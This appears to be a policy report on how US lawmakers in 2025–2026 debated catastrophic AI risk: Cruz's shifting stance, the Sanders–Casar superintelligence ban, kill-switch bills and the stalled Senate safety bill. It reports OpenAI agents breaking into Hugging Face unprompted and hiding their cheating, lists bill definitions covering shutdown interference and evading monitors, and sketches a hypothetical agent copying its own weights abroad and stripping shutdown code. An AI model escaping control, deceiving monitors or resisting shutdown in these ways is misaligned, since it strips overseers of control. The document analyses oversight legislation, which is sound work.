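That September, Cruz released his own five-part framework for AI policy and a first bill to carry it out, the SANDBOX Act. The bill would let companies that develop or use AI ask the government to waive or change federal rules that hinder them. A White House office would coordinate the agencies' decisions, and Congress would get regular reports on how often agencies approved these requests. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* says the bill includes safeguards against fraud and risks to health and public safety.

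J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the bill would make public safety "optional", Common Dreams reported. The worry is reasonable for AI in medicine, where a waiver could remove a rule that protects patients. The bill would have less effect on the risk of losing control of AI, because there are few federal rules on it to waive.

### How Cruz's tone changed

On his podcast in March 2025, Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity. Musk said 10 to 20 percent, and thought it could happen within five to ten years, according to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’*. Cruz replied that the country was in a race with China, and that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese" (PolitiQuote's *We're in a race to win AI*). His preference makes sense if the robots obey their owners,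 but it would hardly matter who built them if they killed everyone, which is the scenario he had asked about.

In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public, Cruz told Raw Story that advances in AI had "very real downside risks" as well as enormous productivity gains. Todd Young, who sits on Cruz's committee, said that summer that Cruz had originally wanted no AI legislation but seemed to have "adopted a different position", according to Gizmodo's *The Future of AI Is in Ted Cruz’s Hands Now*.

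On the daytime talk show *The View* on September 9, Cruz discussed a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic. Coxon had said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Cruz called this "highly disturbing" and repeated Musk's estimate, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Rozen reported for Reuters that Cruz also pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" and said he was working on a bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Talks on the bill had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

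Cruz's tone had clearly changed, and he had become more willing to legislate. The new bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz had opposed a Thune bill on AI in 2024, according to GovTech, and it was probably the same one. But the change began before Coxon's warning. Young had noticed the change weeks earlier, and Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while".

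Cruz may have changed his mind about the danger more than about regulation. His staff had signaled in August that he would probably favor "targeted" action in "truly novel circumstances", which is close to what he wanted in 2024. He may still believe that Congress should pass only narrow AI laws, but now think catastrophic risk deserves one. He was also still telling his joke about robots. Nellis, who founded and later sold an AI company, wrote in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All* (2026) that Cruz repeated it to Politico the same week he went on *The View*.

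### The claim that the warnings are hype

When the Commerce Committee met to vote on several AI bills in July 2024, Cruz said that the existential dangers were "all theoretical; we've never actually seen such damage from AI" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*). A year earlier he had compared the fear of AI to past panics about automobiles, recorded sound, typewriters and weaving machines. People had adapted each time, so he expected them to adapt to AI too.

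The best evidence for these members' view is that AI has not caused anything close to a mass-death event. Most of the warnings are forecasts, and the people making them disagree widely about the odds.

The history is less reassuring than Cruz suggests. Cars have killed millions of people, and governments responded with driving tests, speed limits and seat belt laws. Even if 99 of every 100 technology panics were wrong, the remaining 1 percent would be ten times Don Beyer's one in 1,000. But most past panics were not about extinction, so they are weak evidence about its probability either way.

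At least one Democrat has expressed similar doubts. The ranking member of a committee, its senior member from the minority party, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and told Solender that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. Discounting extreme predictions is an understandable shortcut for a busy lawmaker who hears exaggerated claims from lobbyists every week. But if AI were about to become extremely dangerous, an accurate warning would also sound extreme, and a member would have to look at the evidence to tell it from an exaggerated one.

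Some of that evidence is much stronger than it was in 2024. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, although Cruz had argued that "Humans are responsible for where and how AI is used". Rozen reported that OpenAI called in September for mandatory national safety requirements, partly because AI could accelerate its own development. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed Coxon and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

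Companies can benefit from making their products sound powerful, so their warnings deserve some suspicion. That motive doesn't explain Coxon's warnings well, because he gave up his equity when he left. It also doesn't explain a break-in that embarrassed OpenAI and led senators to demand answers. The break-in shows that AI agents can cause harm their developers did not intend, but not that they could kill everyone. A skeptic can still reasonably ask how a hacking incident would lead to extinction.

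### The claim that they distract from present harms

Cruz has come closest to making this argument. In 2024 he contrasted theoretical dangers with "a real problem", the spread of fake sexual images of real people. He and Klobuchar wrote the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove such images when victims report them. In September 2025, when interviewers asked him about AI's dangers, he talked about that law. He said such images had increased by more than 3,000 percent in a year, and that more than 95 percent of the victims were women or teenage girls.

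In this argument, Congress should start with harms it understands and can reduce, because its time and expertise are limited and time spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on people who are already suffering. Cruz can point out that the Take It Down Act became law while the bills on licensing and testing did not pass.

But there is little sign that catastrophic risk took time away from other AI bills. At the July 2024 meeting, Cruz's committee also considered bills on landslides and on Mexican gangs that poach red snapper, which suggests it had time for several subjects. Cruz also named cybersecurity weaknesses as an AI risk that Congress could "guard against now". The attack on Hugging Face later brought such weaknesses into the debate about losing control of AI.

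Janet Haven, a witness, warned senators in 2023 that hypothetical threats should not distract them, but no member of Congress seems to have made this argument as directly. Democrats often emphasize jobs, privacy and discrimination. In 2026 they faulted a White House proposal for leaving out labor, education, privacy and transparency, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted. But adding those subjects to a bill is different from saying that Congress should ignore extinction.

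### The claim that safety is a cover for censorship

On November 21, 2024, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland, arguing that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to disclose it. The Centre's staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington, and it had spoken at one of Schumer's forums and was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz accepted in the letter that foreign groups may lobby for American AI rules if they register (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

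Cruz's larger complaint was that some technocrats and academics used the word "safety" to cover disinformation, bias and environmental harm, and that they wanted bureaucrats to be able to "censor disfavored code and AI-generated material". As chairman he made a similar accusation against the Future of Privacy Forum, an American nonprofit that had received federal grants to promote the "equitable use of AI". He said the Biden administration's real aim was a system for "policing speech considered objectionable by left-wing arbiters" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*). In June 2025, when he wanted to block state AI laws, he told Republicans that anyone who voted against him was siding with "the DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] speech police", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

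This argument holds only if officials are free to count lawful speech as a safety risk and developers worry enough about those officials to change their models' output. As some evidence for the first condition, Cruz's letter quotes a Commerce Department announcement about guidance to help developers deal with "mis- and disinformation or hate speech and other harmful content". Guidance is not censorship, but a company that wants government contracts might feel obliged to follow it.

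The letter wrongly treats these concerns as if they were all of AI safety. For example, Cruz objects to a draft from the government's standards agency on "Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models". He quotes Yoshua Bengio's warning about automated fake news but leaves out Bengio's much graver warning about rogue AI, which senators had heard the year before. Whether the Centre should have registered is also irrelevant to the quality of its advice.

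Congress can write AI safety rules that don't restrict speech. Romney's 2024 bill, for example, would have allowed mandatory tests only for whether an AI system could help with weapons. Cruz's objection is stronger against the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because its mention of "civil liberties" gives officials wide discretion over what counts as a threat. A narrower definition would fix this without weakening the tests for hacking or loss of control.

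### The claim that big companies are writing their own rules

After the 2026 election, Dario Amodei wrote on X that the next few months would be "an intense time for AI legislation" and that he would push for strong guardrails. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund politicians through political action committees. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, according to Newsweek.

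Cruz had made this argument in more detail in 2024. He said that AI companies exaggerated the dangers of their products, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauded the new bureaucracy for protecting them from competitors. He called this "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of its regulators.

Part of this is plausible. Regulation can favor large companies, and some have asked for it, including OpenAI in 2023 and again in 2026.

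But the companies haven't consistently asked for rules. In May 2025 executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and two other firms told Cruz's committee that they wanted minimal regulation, Axios (2025) reported. When asked about having the government's standards agency set AI standards, Altman said, "I don't think we need it", though he added that it could be helpful (Tech Policy Press). If OpenAI had been exaggerating the danger to win protection from competitors, it would be odd for it to stop then. OpenAI may have told the leaders of each Congress what they wanted to hear. That would support Massie's complaint about the industry's influence, but not Cruz's theory that companies invented the danger to get themselves regulated.

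Cruz also relied on the industry's word when it supported his position. After the 2025 hearing, he said some of the most consequential testimony was that all four executives thought European-style regulation would be "disastrous" (Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). If he distrusts companies that ask for regulation, he should also distrust executives who argue against it.

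Regulatory capture is a good reason to be careful about who writes an AI law, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. It is also a weak argument for having no law, since companies would then write all of their own rules. Congress could reduce the risk of capture with size thresholds and independent verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act. Massie would rather have a president and cabinet secretaries who can break out of what he called a "doom loop", but AI companies can also lobby them and fund presidential campaigns.

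### Doubting the danger and opposing the rules

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the industry's fears of extinction were overstated and that AI companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But two days earlier he had said that the country needed some guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", and that he would call the House back to vote "if we had a solution". He thought the companies were more qualified than Congress to find one, and pointed out that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026).

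Johnson opposed a moratorium on the grounds that America would lose its lead to China, and he told companies that wanted to slow down to do so themselves. But a company that slows down alone would lose ground to its American rivals in the same way. A law that applied to all American companies would at least remove that domestic disadvantage.

Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, takes the danger more seriously. He rejected President Trump's claim that it was a hoax, but he wanted regulation to begin with the industry, which Massie would probably call regulatory capture. Tillis suggested that companies start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate themselves. Congress could then turn some of the results into law.

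Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, distrusts Congress. In 2025 he called AI regulation an "enormously complex problem" and doubted that Congress would produce a framework he could accept. "I'm not a real fan of this place," he told Fox News. He did not oppose all AI rules, however, and had helped defeat the plan to block state AI laws.

These differences affect what might persuade each member. More evidence of AI escaping control could sway someone who thinks the warnings are hype, as it may have swayed Cruz. It would probably have less effect on Ron Johnson, who might need to see a short bill that gave officials little discretion. Addressing Massie's objection would require limits on the industry's political spending.

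Nearly all the members who have publicly dismissed or played down the danger are Republicans. Democrats generally favor heavier regulation, although members of both parties are "all over the map" on AI, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026). Very few Democrats are on record as doubting that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the ranking member who dismissed Coxon's warning did so anonymously. Other Democrats may agree with that member but not want to say so while their party is calling for action. Even that member supported a select committee on AI, partly because it would save other members' staff from learning the subject.

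## Bills to ban superintelligence or require an off switch

Bernie Sanders distrusts AI executives as much as Thomas Massie does, but he believes their warnings. On September 3, 2026, he and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Other members who fear loss of control want a much narrower law ensuring that companies can switch off their systems.

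### From a construction freeze to a ban

Sanders started with data centers, introducing the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 to freeze their construction. He relied heavily on AI leaders' own statements. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes Elon Musk as saying he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. It also cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, who both favored slowing down if other countries did too. The bill, however, would freeze American construction whatever other countries did.

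By September Sanders was arguing that if companies admit they are losing control of AI, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. He also wanted to hold them to their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Such promises are a good argument for a law, because a company that judges for itself when its promise applies has a strong financial reason to decide that it doesn't yet.

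Casar said AI was "less regulated than the average food truck." Both men fear the owners of AI as well as the machines, and in their announcement they attack "AI oligarchs" for building what humans cannot control. Hawley also fears corporate power, but his bills would let companies keep building AI. A ban would address both dangers by preventing anyone from building, and therefore owning, a superintelligence.

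### What the ban would cover

Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on September 23. It would ban building or deploying a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

The summary that Sanders and Casar released three weeks earlier also covered systems that only matched people. OpenAI released a model called Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI. Astra might have been illegal under the summary's wording, but that is less likely under the later wording.

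Both tests would still be hard to apply. A model might beat the average lawyer but not the best one, and the definition as Stan describes it doesn't settle which comparison matters. Letting a system try to disempower humanity isn't a safe way to find out whether it could. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a company might discover that it had already broken the law.

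The sponsors' answer is to look for earlier signs of danger. Casar pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Read broadly, this ban could outlaw some existing models. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to hide their cheating. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, which would be easier to work with than an automatic ban. Under either approach, regulators would have to decide how much deception to allow.

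#### The pause and the new department

The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A cluster of 10,000 advanced chips could reach 10²⁵ operations in under 12 days. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Researchers could keep developing small medical models, but not a large general-purpose model that might also help find drugs.

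The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who opposed the pause could try to end it quickly by approving weak rules, while one who liked it could extend it for years by leaving posts unfilled. Congress could reduce both problems by specifying which rules the department had to set and which posts it had to fill before development resumed.

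After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would have Cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. It would monitor advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

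People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the firm. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties are far harsher than the fines in the other AI safety bills. Because researchers could go to prison, they would need a much clearer definition of the crime than if their employers might only be fined.

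The AI and State Departments would seek international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, and the United States would use tools such as export controls to stop others from building it.

#### Who supports it

Roll Call named only Sanders and Casar as sponsors when they unveiled the bill. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games."

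Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Its supporters were also thinking about the next presidential election. Progressives saw a ban as a top priority for possible Democratic candidates (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*), and Sanders said that candidates had to start talking about it now.

### Two bills for an off switch

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let companies build more powerful AI as long as they could turn it off. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A company would have to comply if it offered such a system to others through an online service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A laboratory that used its most dangerous model only internally would not be covered.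 The Secretary of Homeland Security could fix this when updating the definitions, which the bill requires every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, officials could raise the thresholds but never lower them.

Companies would need the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down completely. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

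- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

After an incident, the Secretary could order the company to respond in proportion to it. The government would have no off switch of its own, so the company's staff would carry out the order and save the model's weights and activity records for investigators. They would then confirm that they had done so, and inspectors would check. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking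 for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill addressed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but the text might not cover it. Axios reported that the agents escaped during a safety exercise, and the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that the exercise was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The sponsors could fix this by covering any system that leaves its test environment without permission. The text is dated July 13, ten days before the announcement, and Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) noted that the sponsors cited the attack later, which may explain why the text does not clearly cover it.

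Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September. It would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, Stanciuc reported. Kennedy asked witnesses in 2024 what good an AI license would do, so his bill suggests that a Republican who doubts the need for licensing can still support an off switch.

Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked it. Paul cited risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), an opinion article that took his side. Unanimous consent would have skipped the hearings and amendments that could have provided some of that understanding. Paul's objection shows that he opposed the bill, but not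 how other senators would have voted.

### An agent that copies itself

Suppose an American company's AI agent is helping a customer with programming. Without being told to, it gains access to its own weights, copies them to servers it has rented abroad and starts running there.

#### Before the escape

The company could not legally have trained the underlying model during the Sanders–Casar pause. After the pause, it would have needed the department's approval, and regulators might have noticed that the agent could subvert its controls. But if the company had trained the model before the law took effect, the agent could presumably have kept operating unless regulators found a prohibited ability, because the bill mainly targets new development.

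Lieu and Moran's bill would have made sure the company could shut the agent down, but it would not have required the company to protect the weights from the agent or to test whether the agent would try to copy them. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page, says the bill requires testing before deployment, but the bill's text contains no such requirement. Kennedy's shutdown mechanism would have helped only if someone used it before the agent copied itself elsewhere.

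#### After the escape

Lieu and Moran's bill would let the government act at once, even if the agent had hurt nobody, because a system that obtains its own weights without authorization meets the bill's definition of loss of control. The Secretary could order the company to stop running the agent, and investigators might be able to use the saved records to find where the copy had gone.

But the copy would keep running, because it would no longer depend on the company's computers. The Secretary can issue emergency orders only to companies the bill covers, and the bill does not clearly let the Secretary make the foreign hosting company disconnect a customer. A developer could write shutdown code into the model's software, but an agent skilled enough to copy itself might remove that code.

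The 15-day reporting deadline makes this worse. If every copy made one more copy each day, a single escaped agent would become 32,768 by the deadline, compared with eight under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline. Real growth would probably be much slower, because each copy of an advanced model needs expensive chips, but a government that learns of an escape two weeks late has lost its best chance to contain it.

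Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the new department could supervise the escaped system's destruction if it counted as superintelligence, but the department would first have to find every copy. Prison sentences might make other companies more careful but would not deter the system. Dissolving the company could backfire if it dispersed the engineers who best understood the system, so the government should wait until they had helped to find it.

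Congress could improve either bill by requiring companies to report immediately when a model copies itself, and by letting the government order American cloud companies to cut off the copy. It would need other governments' help to cut off copies on servers abroad. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu as worrying about hacks by "advanced closed-weight models". Developers don't release the weights of these models, so an off switch should work well until a copy gets out.

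### What the pause is for

Stopping development doesn't by itself make AI easier to control. The sponsors want time to set up a regulator and write rules, which could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed most of its agencies within about four months of the 2002 law that created it, but those agencies already existed. The AI department would have to hire specialists whom companies pay far more than the government does.

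Researchers might also use the time to learn how to control more powerful systems, but the pause would end once the department had staff and rules, whether or not they had succeeded. Developers could keep buying chips during the pause. If their computing power doubled every year, they would have four times as much after two years, and they might then make a larger and less predictable jump in capability. The charter system could prevent this if the department were willing to refuse permission.

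The ban on superintelligence has the opposite problem, because it would stay in force even if scientists solved alignment. Malo Bourgon's 2023 proposal was better in this respect, because countries would hold off on building smarter-than-human AI only until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but the repeal would need the same votes and presidential signature as any other law.

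Sanders responds to those who would rather slow down gradually by comparing AI development to a car speeding toward a cliff, whose driver has to "hit the brakes", Stan reported. The comparison is persuasive if the next generation of models could cause a catastrophe. If the danger is several generations away, testing each new model would keep more of the benefits than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI seems to hold a similar view. He supports Lieu and Moran's bill, but said of the ban that "a more measured approach is necessary".

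### Foreign developers

Roll Call reported that some critics, including people in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry." That is a good reason to prefer a law to voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address what happens if the United States pauses and China does not.

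Sanders addressed it by telling Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had understood that he needed to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The precedent is encouraging, because in 1987 the two rivals agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let inspectors check. But Reagan did not destroy America's missiles before Gorbachev agreed to do the same, so the precedent supports the bill's diplomacy better than its immediate pause.

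An American pause might still help negotiations by showing that the United States was serious. It could also hurt them, since China would have less reason to offer concessions for a pause that had already begun. As a compromise, Congress could pass a law that would start the pause only when other leading countries accepted similar limits, which is close to what Hassabis and Amodei said they would support. But if superintelligence were only months away, waiting for an agreement could be more dangerous than pausing alone.

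The off-switch bills mostly avoid this problem, but they would do little about a foreign system that escaped and attacked American computers.

### Who decides to shut a system down

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) objected that it was unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu and Moran's text answers the first question by having the Secretary of Homeland Security give the orders. It partly answers the second by allowing anything from suspending a few accounts to a full shutdown. Officials writing the rules would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backups, because hospitals or power companies might depend on the system.

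The bill is weaker on when a shutdown is justified. A system that pursues any unintended goal could meet its definition of loss of control, and AI systems often misunderstand instructions. A Secretary who disliked a company could use a minor malfunction as a pretext for a shutdown order. The order would have to be proportionate and a court could eventually review it, but the company's service might be down in the meantime. Limiting the definition to systems that resist correction or cause serious harm would reduce this risk.

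Lieu argues that the government already shuts AI systems down, with fewer rules. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. Lieu called the order "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and complained that officials had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His example makes a strong case for writing a procedure in advance, even for members who worry about giving officials too much power.

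## The stalled Senate safety bill of September 2026 and the plans for 2027

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to, so the attack gave members of Congress a real example of AI doing damage on its own.

The alarm spread much further on September 8, when Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Samuel Marks, who still worked there, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". Solender reported that dozens of members had called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans.

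Coxon's central claim, about what AI developers believed, was much the same as what Helen Toner had told senators in 2024. The break-in was better evidence that AI can act dangerously, but the resignation seems to have drawn a bigger response. Members were probably reacting to the public attention as well as to the danger, though the break-in may have made them more willing to believe Coxon.

Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought regulating AI should be easy compared with reducing the national debt. "This is so straightforward," he said, because even the industry wanted rules. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, wanted to make AI a top priority in the next Congress. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. They may well have meant it, but the request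 carried little political risk. Johnson controlled the schedule, and if he refused, they could blame Republicans for the delay seven weeks before an election.

### What the Senate negotiators discussed

Before Coxon resigned, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were already working on a Senate bill, the most serious attempt at a law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Cruz had scheduled a committee markup before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Two days after Coxon's warning, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators looked ready to introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disagreements over how far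 the bill should go.

The negotiators did not publish a text, so the terms come from Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would cover only the most advanced models and give their developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing "catastrophic risks". Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that they were doing so and send government auditors to test the products.

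She could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and the strictness of the law would depend on that. American courts sometimes judge a precaution by comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a $50 million test would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 1,000. The test would prevent $100 million in expected harm, so a company that skipped it would be acting unreasonably. If the test lowered the chance by only one in 10,000, it would prevent $10 million in expected harm, and the company could defend skipping it. For most AI disasters, nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a duty of care would probably need detailed rules as well.

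The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and to let companies challenge that decision in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would have. One important detail is whether the government's order would take effect before the court ruled. If it did, a company might lose months of sales over a mistake. If the government had to win in court first, the company could release a dangerous model in the meantime, and nobody could recall it if the company had published the weights.

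In return for these powers, states could no longer enforce their own laws on certain AI risks, such as the use of a model to design nuclear or biological weapons. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar trade. This trade gives each side something it badly wants, since Cruz had long tried to override state AI laws and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models.

Cruz described the bill's subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, wanted AI models tested for whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. These are mainly dangers of misuse, but the July attack was a failure of control. A broad definition of catastrophic risk could have covered both, but a law that closely followed Cruz's description would have dealt mainly with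 misuse, even though the senators were responding to a loss of control.

### Why the talks stalled

On September 14, Thune said that Congress could set limits on the most serious dangers without the United States losing its lead in AI. AI-related stocks fell worldwide that day because several industry leaders had called for slower development. One was Dario Amodei, whose essay described AI as an existential threat, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026).

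President Trump rejected the calls for more oversight. According to Roll Call, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. Rozen took this to mean that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules.

By the next day Thune was less confident and wondered whether the bill would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote. Several Senate Republicans said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch that day, a week after Coxon's warning.

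Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said the two sides still had not agreed and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

The senators had at least one substantive dispute, over who would run the safety tests. Cantwell wanted scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Some of these laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their scientists know which information would help someone build a bomb. The Commerce Department has researchers who specialize in AI safety. Each department would be better at some of the tests, and a bill could use both. But Cantwell also objected to overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, so the testing dispute affected the main trade. She was not formally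 part of the talks, but Cruz would have found it hard to hold a bipartisan markup over her objections.

Trump's position made a deal less valuable to everyone. Republican senators would have had to defy him weeks before an election for a bill he would probably veto. Klobuchar would have had to give up state laws that existed or would soon take effect. Even if Trump signed the bill, his Commerce Secretary would decide how strictly to enforce it.

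Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they expected to have more power in January. Solender found that many were already describing AI as something they would deal with in 2027. No Democrat is on record as delaying the talks for this reason, and Klobuchar said throughout that she wanted an agreement. But a party that expects to gain seats in an election will usually demand better terms beforehand than a party that expects to lose them. The prospect of Democratic gains should have made Cruz and Thune keener to settle, and Trump may be why it did not.

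By September 2026, Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar all accepted that some catastrophic risks from AI deserved a federal law, although Cruz had mocked such fears in 2023. They could not agree on who should test the models and what the states should give up, and the president did not want a law at all. These disagreements explain the bill's failure better than disbelief in the risks does.

### A blocked bill and a voluntary accord

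On the day news of the standstill broke, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to advanced models before their release. Cruz blocked the bill by objecting, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

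If the board had enough staff, forty-five days would be long enough to run the month-long check for a "sleeper agent" that Jack Clark described to House members, along with other tests. Romney's 2024 bill would have allowed twice as long. With access alone, the board could discover a danger but not stop a release, so the value of such a bill depends on what the government can do about bad results.

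Cruz's objection is weak evidence of his beliefs about AI. He was trying to negotiate his own bill, and if Warner's had passed, Democrats would have had their safety tests without giving up any state laws. A senator could have objected for that reason whether he was deeply worried about AI or wanted no law at all. Warner must have known that someone would probably object, but his request put Cruz's opposition on the record five weeks before the midterms. Warner said he would keep pushing the bill. The Senate did pass two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the IRS.

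President Trump met AI executives at the White House that same Tuesday. Johnson appeared with Trump, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord is not specifically about machines that far exceed human ability.

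Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

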